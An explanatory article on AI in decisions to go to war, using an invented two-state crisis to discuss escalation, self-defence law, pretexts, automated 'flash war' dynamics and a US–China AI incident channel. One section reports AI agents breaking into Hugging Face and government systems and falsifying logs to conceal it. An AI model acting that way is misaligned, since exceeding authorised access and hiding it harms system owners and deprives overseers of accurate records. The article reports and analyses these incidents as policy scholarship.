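# Artificial intelligence in decisions to use military force: escalation, manufactured pretexts and human control

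## How states decide to use force, and where AI enters

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin or join an armed conflict. Lawyers distinguish it from decisions about how to fight once a conflict has begun, and a different body of law governs each. A small group usually makes the decision: a head of government, a few ministers, senior officers and intelligence chiefs. They rarely witness the events they are deciding about, so they rely on reports that other people have selected, translated and summarised.

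*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as the capacity of machines to imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour. Most of the systems discussed here rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Armed forces use such programs to sort intelligence, propose targets and compare plans, and some weapons attack without further human approval. AI raises two separate worries. The first is that a government might go to war over an event that never happened, or that it misread, because a machine misled its officials or acted before they could stop it. The second is that AI might make it easier for a government that already wants a war to produce a reason for one.

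### One incident, from the river to the Security Council

Ostra and Vell are two invented states separated by a river, with a long-running dispute over a dam. At 2:10 one morning, microphones on Ostra's bank detect four explosions, and a patrol of six soldiers stops answering its radio.

The sensor report comes within seconds. A program trained on recordings of gunfire labels the sounds as mortar fire and places the firing point on Vell's side. The program matches new signals to patterns in its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a report on military decision support that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. If the recordings included no quarry blasting in a narrow valley, the program may label a quarry blast as mortar fire.

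By three o'clock, intelligence analysts in the capital are combining the sound report with satellite images, intercepted calls and social media posts. Software already does much of this work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, tracks vehicles with image-recognition models, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Wood, Robbins and colleagues take this description from Palantir, and remark that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Language models can also draft the written assessment. Ostra's two-sentence assessment is that Vell's army probably shelled the patrol and will probably attack again within 48 hours.

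Those two sentences rest on very different kinds of evidence. Where a shell came from is a question of ballistics, but whether Vell attacks again depends on what people in Vell decide. CSET's report stresses that analysts lack both accurate models of human interactions and directly observed data about them, and data about war is scarce in any case. A minister who reads "probably" twice on one page can't easily tell that the evidence behind each is so different.

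Next, the defence staff write an options paper. Ostra could protest and demand a joint inquiry, shell the firing point, or seize the far bank. Software could simulate Vell's reply to each option and rank the options according to the goals its operators had given it. The international lawyer Roscini (2026), writing on self-defence in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, separates three kinds of system. Descriptive systems organise and present data, predictive systems forecast, and prescriptive systems also recommend. The map of the explosions is descriptive, the 48-hour warning is predictive, and a ranked list of options is prescriptive.

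A careful options paper would also weigh two possible errors: the damage to Ostra if it waits and the attack comes, and the damage Ostra would do if it struck when no attack was coming. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, the legal scholars Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) point out that health officials routinely make this kind of calculation, and they doubt that political and military leaders do so before using force. They think machine learning might push leaders to make it routinely too.

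The prime minister decides at five, with her advisers present and the paper in front of her. She can ignore every forecast in it, but the software has already helped determine what she believes happened, what she expects to happen next and which options she considers.

At eight the prime minister speaks to the nation, shows a drone image of the riverbank, and has her ambassador write to the United Nations Security Council. Software could translate the speech, choose the most telling image or sharpen a blurred one. It could also generate a fake recording of a general in Vell giving the order to fire. Deeks and colleagues expected in 2018 that states and other groups might forge military orders, politicians' statements or threats of war to gain an advantage in decisions about using force. A third party that wanted the two countries at war could also slip a false intercept to Ostra's analysts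 earlier, at three in the morning, and the prime minister would then repeat it in good faith.

In *Technology and tactics*, the engineers Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a system similar to this chain. One set of models watches sensor networks for departures from peacetime patterns, and another searches intelligence, media reports and transcripts for outliers. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third set of models that suggests strategies. Because the leader sees the analysis both directly and through those strategies, one early mistake can look like two sources agreeing, a flaw that would matter in Ostra. Assaad and Williams know of no state that yet uses AI decision support in the resort to force, except indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. This is only weak evidence that none does, because governments keep such deliberations secret.

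### Weapons, targeting tools and advice on going to war

Arguments about "military AI" often run together three things that raise different problems.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Roscini cites Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, as an example of a system already in service with some autonomy. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI.

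A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments, targets or options to a person who decides. Commanders use such systems in war, for instance to find and rank targets; the US military's Maven and the Israeli tool Lavender are the best-known cases. Decision support in the resort to force would help a government judge whether to go to war. An officer who selects targets must follow international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, while a cabinet deciding whether to use force must follow the United Nations Charter. The officer also has more chances to learn from results, with many proposed targets to review in a week and some feedback on how they turned out, while a cabinet may face a decision about going to war once in a generation.

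Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of system often fails to carry over to another. In the river example, the 48-hour forecast kills nobody, so the objection that a weapon kills without a person's approval doesn't apply to it. Concern that ministers trust forecasts too much is likewise irrelevant to a gun that fires before any minister is involved. The distinction between weapons and advisory systems can still blur because, as Roscini notes, a system's function may depend on how a force configures it and on that force's rules of engagement.

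Erskine and Miller identify two ways AI could become involved in a state's resort to force. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine calculates and carries out an action that itself begins a conflict. Their examples are rival states' autonomous aircraft or submarines reacting to one another, and automatic responses to cyber attacks. If Ostra had connected its microphones to a battery of guns programmed to return fire, it would have shelled Vell at eleven minutes past two, without an assessment, an options paper or the prime minister's involvement. Deeks and colleagues say that existing automatic defences mostly block or intercept attacks, and they regard machine-learning systems able to launch counter-attacks as a new problem.

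The other route is decision support, where people still make the final decision about whether to fight. Erskine and Miller want scholars to shift their attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". They complain that diplomats have hardly begun to do so, since efforts at regulation, including the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, focus on the battlefield. They call direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal is still speculative. Their evidence includes reported tests of software to predict enemy attacks, one of them by contractors working with US special forces, and agreements in late 2024 under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence and security work. This is good evidence of interest and access, but it does not show that any cabinet has consulted a model before a war.

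Erskine's (2025) policy report from the same research project, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists four "complications" to expect. Machines may displace human judgement and so affect deterrence and escalation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag, may erode officials' expertise. Opaque algorithms may make a decision to go to war harder to defend as legitimate. The systems may also change organisations and chains of command, for better or worse. Many governments and campaigners respond to such worries by demanding meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires a person to understand a use of force and be able to direct and stop it.

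### Three ways a conflict grows

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by the American research institute RAND, distinguished three mechanisms of escalation.

A state escalates deliberately when it raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send the enemy a signal. Ostra would escalate deliberately if it bombed an airfield deep inside Vell to force Vell's army back from the river.

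Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Say Ostra sends drones over Vell to look for the mortar. Ostra's officers see this as reconnaissance, but the drones pass over Vell's main air-defence radar, and Vell's officers conclude that a bombing raid is coming. The RAND study attributes inadvertent escalation largely to vague thresholds, which are subjective and can shift during a conflict. It recommends that each side state plainly which acts it would treat as grave.

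Accidental escalation comes from error, malfunction or unauthorised action. If a crew in Vell entered the wrong coordinates during a night exercise and hit the patrol, that was an accident. Inadvertent and accidental escalation together make up unintended escalation.

Automatic systems can cause either of those last two. It is an accident if guns fire because a faulty sensor reported shelling. Inadvertent escalation occurs when the guns fire as their owners intended but a rival mistakes the salvo for the start of an invasion, which testing for malfunctions would not have caught.

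Escalation also does not have to end in war. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judges that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation.

### What the Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Security Council may take military action if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council.

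In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice treated a use of force as an "armed attack" only if its scale and effects were serious enough, so four mortar rounds might not qualify. The United States disagrees and treats "armed attack" and "use of force" as equivalent.

Customary law sets two further conditions on the use of force, even for a state that has suffered an armed attack. Force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available, and it must be proportionate. Most scholars, including Roscini, measure proportionality against the aim of stopping the attack rather than the attack's size, though size still counts as evidence. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the Court found that the United States' destruction of two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was not a proportionate response to the mining of one American warship,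 which had not sunk.

Timing is the most difficult issue. If Vell's mortars are still firing, Ostra may shoot back. If the shelling has stopped and there is no sign of more, a later strike starts to look like a reprisal, which the law forbids. If the shelling is part of a wider campaign, Ostra may generally act to prevent the next attack.

Lawyers dispute what a state may do before an attack has begun. Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". Those who would allow earlier action usually start from a letter that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 about the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces had destroyed. Webster wrote that the necessity for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many scholars and some states accept force against an attack that is imminent in roughly this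 sense. Some would also permit force in the "last feasible window of opportunity", especially against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction, even when the attack may be some way off. Roscini considers anticipatory self-defence still open to debate. He argues that if it is law, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that no time remains for alternatives, and that force against a merely possible attack has no legal basis.

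Machine learning is relevant to this dispute because, as Deeks and colleagues suggest, it could help a state estimate how likely an adversary's preparations are to turn into an attack. But a likely attack is not necessarily imminent. An 80 per cent forecast of an attack within a month fails Roscini's test on two counts, because the attack may not come and because a month leaves time to negotiate. On the "last window" view, the same forecast might be enough if the forecasters added that Ostra could not stop the attack later.

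If the forecast is wrong, Ostra may have broken the law. In Erskine's policy report, Deeks considers errors caused by poor training, an adversary tampering with a system's data, or unforeseen interactions between two automated systems. She concludes that a use of force based on such an error is probably unlawful unless the state's mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the state can invoke another recognised excuse. She describes this area of law as nascent, and there is not yet a settled standard for how much a government must test a system before it can reasonably rely on it.

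### Why it pays to have been attacked

A casus belli, Latin for an occasion of war, is an act or event that provokes a war or that a government uses to justify one. The term applies whether or not the government is honest about its reasons. If Vell shelled the patrol and Ostra fights for that reason, the shelling is a casus belli but not a pretext.

A pretext is a stated reason for using force that conceals the real one. The event behind it may be invented, staged, distorted or entirely real. If Ostra's cabinet had decided in the spring to seize the dam and was waiting for an excuse, a genuine attack by Vell would serve as a pretext, even if everything the cabinet said about the mortars was true. A false flag operation is an act staged so that another party gets the blame, for example if Ostra's own agents cross the river in Vell's uniforms and fire on the patrol. If Ostra's government sincerely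 believes a program that has mistaken a quarry blast for a mortar, its stated reason is a mistake rather than a pretext. The government could give the same speech at eight in the morning in all of these cases, so outsiders could not tell from the speech alone which had happened.

That speech is very useful to Ostra. Seizing the far bank is aggression unless Ostra has suffered an armed attack, in which case it may be self-defence. Article 51 also covers collective self-defence, so Ostra's allies may then lawfully join in, and a defence treaty may even oblige them to. Voters who would never send their children to die for a dam may accept war after six soldiers are killed. A claim that Vell is about to attack is useful in some of the same ways, and it is harder to disprove, because if no attack comes, Ostra can say its own strike prevented it.

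Each part of the legal case also depends on a claim of fact: that an attack took place, that Vell carried it out, that it was serious, that more attacks will follow, and that talks would fail. Ostra's own sensors and analysts supply most of the evidence, and outsiders may be unable to check it for weeks. The Security Council can investigate, but each of its five permanent members can veto a finding of aggression, even one against itself.

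Convincing fakes also help states that are rightly accused. If Vell did fire, and Ostra releases an authentic recording of the order, Vell can call the recording a fake and expect some listeners to believe it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it grows as people learn how good fakes have become.

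## The case that AI makes unintended escalation more likely

Some strategists think that two competent governments can end up in a war both are trying to avoid, and that AI makes this more likely. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, supplied the underlying logic. The political scientist Barry Posen explained in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how ordinary military operations could lead to such a war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, and James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, have since applied the argument to autonomous weapons and machine learning.

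### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) described two sides that each fear an attack and know the other is afraid too. Because a frightened opponent is more dangerous, a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect. Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this predicament even if they understood it.

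Suppose Ostra loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if Vell strikes first, and 60 if Ostra strikes first, because Vell would hit back with whatever it had left. Let p be Ostra's estimate of the chance that Vell will attack. The expected loss is 100p from waiting and 60 from striking, so striking is the better option once p exceeds 60 per cent, and governments are rarely that sure. Now suppose better targeting lets Ostra destroy most of Vell's guns in the first salvo, which cuts the loss from striking first to 20. Striking is now the better option once p exceeds 20 per cent, even though Ostra thinks Vell is no more likely to attack than before.

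The multiplier applies when both sides have the new weapons. Vell's ministers think there is a 15 per cent chance that Ostra will attack because it wants the dam, which is below the threshold of 20 per cent. But they also suspect that even if Ostra has no such plan, it may have misread Vell's troop movements and attack out of fear. If they put the chance of that at 10 per cent, the total is 15 plus a tenth of the remaining 85, or 23.5 per cent, which is above the threshold, so Vell should strike. Ostra's ministers can do the same calculation, and once they expect Vell to reason this way, their own estimate rises sharply and they should strike sooner. With the old threshold of 60 per cent, the same suspicions would leave both sides far from attacking.

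This model leaves out a great deal. A real government can also disperse its forces or call its adversary, and it doesn't know in advance what its losses would be. Still, the model shows that AI could make war more likely by making a first strike look less damaging to the side that launches it, even if no one becomes more hostile or more mistaken.

Fear can also start with a faulty warning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at any given level of spending, reducing one usually increases the other. A country whose forces would not survive a first strike has good reason to tune its system so that it misses no planes, which will cause more false alarms. Nuclear forces have had such false alarms, and officers disbelieved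 them in time.

### Threats to the forces that would hit back

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first strike. Schelling measured it by the number of missiles a country could expect to have left after such an attack. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and needs 100 to retaliate. An enemy whose missiles each have a 50% chance of destroying their target would have to fire two at each, 800 in all, to reduce the 400 to 100. If better targeting raises that chance to 75%, the enemy needs only 400 missiles. Better targeting can therefore make an arsenal that looked safe a year earlier look vulnerable.

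Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI-enhanced surveillance and precision weapons could help a state locate another's mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. The threatened state might then launch early in a crisis to avoid losing its weapons, while the state with better sensors might be emboldened to attack them.

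Posen explained how this fear can arise even when nobody intends to attack nuclear weapons. He considered a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union in which Western aircraft attack Soviet air defences and Western navies hunt Soviet submarines. NATO would have ordinary military reasons for both operations, but Moscow could see them as the start of an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. In the terms used earlier, this is inadvertent escalation.

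A state could mistake a conventional attack for an attack on its nuclear forces when the same systems serve both. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated, AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of weapon. The attacker may want only to disrupt conventional operations, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. This concern dates from the Cold War, and Johnson's *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022) revisits it for AI-enabled conventional weapons, adding that the digital information around a modern crisis may make such misreadings easier.

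The war in Ukraine is probably the closest test so far. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar, the kind of target that worried Posen. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drone attacks, as grounds for using nuclear weapons. But Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that most of its deterrent was never in danger. SIPRI itself expects key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, because even an attacker with excellent sensors needs many weapons to destroy silos, submarines and scattered airbases. India, Pakistan and North Korea have smaller and less varied forces, so the argument that AI makes escalation more likely applies more strongly to them.

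But leaders act on what they believe about their forces, so exaggerated claims about what AI can find could frighten a government as much as a real breakthrough would.

### Less time, and advice that nobody can check

In the river crisis, Ostra's prime minister had nearly three hours between the explosions and her decision. Suppose that Vell buys a system that can find Ostra's guns and destroy them within ten minutes. Ostra's commanders now need permission to fire or move by 2:20, before the analysts have looked at any satellite images. They can't count on waking the prime minister in time, so they ask her for permission in advance, and she gives it on a quiet afternoon while imagining a different crisis. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but together they remove her from the decision, which nobody intended. Vell's commanders can see that Ostra's guns now react faster, so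 they will want advance permission too.

The danger depends on how a state keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States hold some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which creates a delay that software cannot remove. Geography also matters because a missile has only a short distance to travel between India and Pakistan. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise any nuclear use at critical points, which would deliberately slow the decision.

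AI shortens the work before a missile launch, such as finding a target, choosing a weapon and passing the order, but not the missile's flight. Defenders can use AI too, and software that spots preparations for an attack a day earlier gives them an extra day to respond. The claim that AI leaves leaders with less time therefore assumes that attackers save more time than defenders gain from earlier warning. That may well be true of cyber attacks and drones, but it isn't obvious for an invasion that takes weeks to prepare.

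A leader with little time depends more on advice, and machine learning often gives advice without reasons that anyone can inspect. A minister who receives a bare forecast of attack can accept or reject it, but can't easily find a weak assumption in it and ask for a second opinion on that. SIPRI adds that formatting and wording can push a leader towards an escalatory conclusion even when the system recommends nothing, and that fluent conversation can lead users to overrate what a model can do. Even officials who know exactly how a system works may lack the time to check a particular output.

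Software is weak at forecasting intentions, as Ostra's 48-hour warning illustrated. This matters especially in a nuclear crisis because, as SIPRI points out, deterrence depends on signals and on whether the other side believes them.

The opacity of AI advice does not by itself make escalation more likely, because a recommendation to wait can be just as hard to inspect as a recommendation to strike. Opaque advice could lead to escalation if the systems themselves lean towards force, as some language models have done in simulated crises, or if officials find a warning harder to ignore than a reassurance. The second condition is plausible, since a minister who dismisses a correct warning may lose an army, while one who acts on a false warning can often say that the action prevented the attack.

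### When automatic systems answer each other

So far a person has still made the decision, however badly informed. Suppose instead that Ostra and Vell both automate their replies, and that each system answers every attack with one 1.2 times as large. The tenth reply is then about 6.2 times the size of the first attack. If each reply is instead 0.8 times the size of the last attack, the tenth is only about 0.11 times the size of the first attack, and the exchange fades.

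The two sides can use different ratios, and whether the violence grows depends on the product of the two. If Ostra replies at 1.5 and Vell at 0.6, each round trip multiplies the violence by 0.9 and it dies away, although Ostra's rule looks reckless by itself. If Vell moves to 0.9, the product is 1.35 and the violence grows. Ostra can't tell which situation it is in unless it knows Vell's rule, which Vell will keep secret.

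The ratio can exceed one even when both governments intend to de-escalate. Suppose both instruct their systems to respond with 0.9 times the force used against them. If each system overestimates the attack it has suffered by a third, the effective ratio is again 1.2 (0.9 × 4/3), and each government would sincerely believe that the other was escalating.

Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook about flies to more than $23 million. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The biologist Michael Eisen, who worked this out, found that the prices changed only about once a day. Two fixed rules that nobody was monitoring were enough to make the prices spiral, even without machine speed.

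Speed determines whether someone watching can step in. If ten steps happen at one a day, people have more than a week to change the rule, but at one a second all ten are over before an officer has read the first alert. Scharre calls the military version a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that fighting starts or spreads before people can intervene. He argues that testing can't rule this out, because neither side can test its software against the enemy's secret software.

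He takes the name from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. The Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and recovered.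 Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The comparison holds up well on the central point. The programs did what their owners had asked, nobody intended the crash, and the danger came from the programs in combination. They followed simple rules, which suggests that cleverer software wouldn't necessarily help. Scharre himself stresses the big difference, which is that war has no referee who can pause the fighting for five seconds. A sinking also can't be reversed the way a trade can.

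Other differences weaken his argument. A program can sell the same contract a hundred times in a minute, but a missile battery runs out of missiles, and a warship needs hours to reach the next fight. These physical limits slow escalation, and the futures market had no equivalent. Cyber operations are much more like the market, because they are easy to repeat and reach their targets almost at once. Swarms of cheap drones already within range of each other are also much more like it. There is no publicly known case of a flash war in any of these settings.

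### Fast machines and slow governments

The main objection to this argument is that machines can speed up a battle without speeding up the political decisions that lead to war. Two drone fleets might destroy each other over the river in forty seconds, but the governments of Ostra and Vell could still take a week to decide what the clash meant. History gives this objection considerable support, since policymakers have authorised nearly all wars, as CNAS pointed out in the judgment cited earlier.

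Defenders of the argument reply that the situation may already be worse when leaders begin their week of deliberation. Soldiers may be dead, both armies may be on alert, and voters may be asking why the government hasn't responded. Any authority that leaders delegated in advance is also already in use. Some governments must decide overnight because waiting until morning could leave them unable to retaliate.

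In Schelling's calculation, delay is dangerous only if being struck first is much worse than striking first, and this condition seems to matter most. If both armies would survive a first strike, a government can lose all its drones without having to respond at once. But a few seconds of confused firing can matter a great deal when one side's missiles might be destroyed within hours. The argument that AI makes unintended escalation more likely is therefore much stronger for small nuclear forces in range of a capable neighbour than for an ordinary border clash, though in both cases the vulnerability of the forces matters more than the speed of the machines.

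### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026 AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, caused a new kind of incident that no government had ordered. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

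There is no public sign that Australia or the United States took the intrusions for a hostile act by another state, and Australia attributed the breach to a company's agent. But these were easy cases. Australia is an American ally, the American sites were in the company's home country, neither government was in a military crisis, and a breach of a health portal is far below the level of an armed attack. A harder case would be an American company's agent breaking into a Chinese air-defence network during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese officials would find the same evidence as if the Pentagon had sent it: an intruder that had come from the United States and tried to cover its tracks.

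The American government might not know the truth in time to tell them. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Washington had denied American involvement during that week, it could have been honest but would still have been guessing.

### The US–China incident channel

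A new channel between Washington and Beijing could help with this sort of problem. Schelling argued in 1960, in an essay reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), that cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack is compatible with a national military policy and may even improve a country's own military position. The two governments took some time to apply that idea to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the danger as theoretical and turned to American export controls. Interest revived in 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

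On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, refers to "AI incidents". Neither version defines an incident, and the White House version does not name the agencies that would run the channel or the events that would trigger its use. Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Channel for "Super Intelligence" Incidents* (2026, in Arabic) reports that before the summit the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups as subjects of discussion. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due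 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Specialists described to VOA what a working version might need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, an agent that entered a military network without causing damage might not count. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly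 about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The channel doesn't obviously cover clashes between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, which would more naturally cover them. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even if both countries keep to that, the word "major" excludes the small automatic exchanges that would start a flash war.

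The recipient of a message through the channel would also have to believe it. A government would call an intrusion an accident whether one of its companies had lost control of an agent or the government had ordered the intrusion itself. Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks, but a recipient in Beijing or Washington could not do so from the message alone. The recipient would need evidence, such as the company's logs, and the sender might be reluctant to give a rival details of its most advanced models. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such sensitive information.

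## The case that AI can make decisions about force more careful

People who expect AI to make decisions about force more careful point to how badly humans make them now. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), cites Napoleon's invasion of Russia, the Gallipoli landings, NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Armies have built large staffs and elaborate procedures to prevent such mistakes, and still make them. A computer can process more information than a staff can and doesn't need sleep. A crisis can also impair a leader's judgment. The introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people short of time fall back on mental shortcuts, and that a leader may be old, ill or under great strain.

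American commanders who make this case usually promise that people will stay in control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but stay subordinate to human authority. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Cotton with approval in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* and goes further. He thinks nuclear strategy mostly means anticipating how an enemy will react in situations without precedent. He concludes that if AI models can do that better than people, "then it's irresponsible not to use them".

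The argument sets a reasonable standard. A system doesn't have to be perfect, as long as officials make fewer or less serious mistakes with it than without it. But Peters's conclusion depends on AI meeting that standard, and machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. Ten tired analysts who misread a photograph will probably misread it in different ways, and one of them may notice, whereas ten copies of a program will make the same mistake and can report high confidence in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these tools, concede that armies understand the flaws of their present methods fairly well and the flaws of AI much less.

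So the comparison has to be made one task at a time.

### More sources than a staff can read

Programs can search far more material than analysts. An essay in War on the Rocks (2022), an American outlet for defence commentary, suggested that machine learning could look for correlations across large volumes of open and secret intelligence, even where the sources contradict one another or an adversary has tampered with them. In the river crisis, Ostra's analysts had no reason to open the file of a quarry four kilometres away. A program that searched everything could have found the quarry's blasting notice for that night.

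Some research aims to develop this kind of check. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes REASON, a programme run by an American intelligence research agency to develop software that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions. A tool like that would give Ostra's prime minister the best objection to the assessment on her desk, which would probably help her more than a second forecast.

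Cross-checking can prevent many false alarms if the programs' errors are independent. Suppose that on nights when something has exploded but nobody has fired a mortar, the sound program and the program that reads satellite images each wrongly report a mortar 10 per cent of the time. If Ostra acts only when both agree, and their errors are independent, it will be wrong on 1 per cent of such nights, though it will also miss more real attacks. But a quarry blast produces a flash and a dust cloud as well as a bang. If the same blast fools both programs, the figure stays close to 10 per cent, and officials will feel surer than before because two sources agree.

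An enemy can cause the same problem on purpose. Probasco and colleagues point out that some adversaries are good at deception, and that a single very active sensor can flood a system with data from one perspective. CSET warned in an earlier report that a government might discover, when war seemed close, that someone had compromised one of its AI systems. It might then escalate deliberately because it no longer knew which of its forces it could rely on. People may also check less. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to verify the information they receive, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear they will stop if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

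Even so, this is the most persuasive part of the case, because the prime minister can check the result herself. She can't inspect the reasoning behind a 48-hour forecast, but she can read a blasting notice and have someone telephone the quarry without knowing how the program found the notice.

### Earlier warning

Some of the people most worried about AI and escalation accept that it could improve early warning. Paul Scharre, who first made the "flash war" argument, and Michael Depp wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, if governments implemented it properly. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association) that many of the experts who expect AI to destabilise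 nuclear relations also see a benefit in better warning and tracking. He concludes that speeding up nuclear decisions or taking people out of them would probably do more harm than good.

By Schelling's reasoning, warning could help because it reduces the loss from being struck first. In the earlier example, a country lost 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so the threshold for attacking was a 20 per cent chance of being attacked. Suppose both countries now get enough warning to move their guns before an attack lands, which cuts the loss from being struck first to 70. The threshold rises to 20/70, or about 29 per cent. Vell's ministers, who put the chance of an attack at 23.5 per cent, should now wait.

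This works only if they use the warning to move their guns. The 2022 War on the Rocks essay suggests that AI could help a commander anticipate an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike "and thus more rapidly preempt" them, but it also describes the extra time as potentially stabilising. A government with three days' notice could use the time to disperse its forces and call its rival, or to attack first.

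How a state uses AI probably depends on how secure it feels. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. He describes this as a judgement made at an early stage of the technology. If he is right, early warning will mainly benefit states that were already fairly secure, while insecure states, which most need time to think, will be the most likely to misuse AI.

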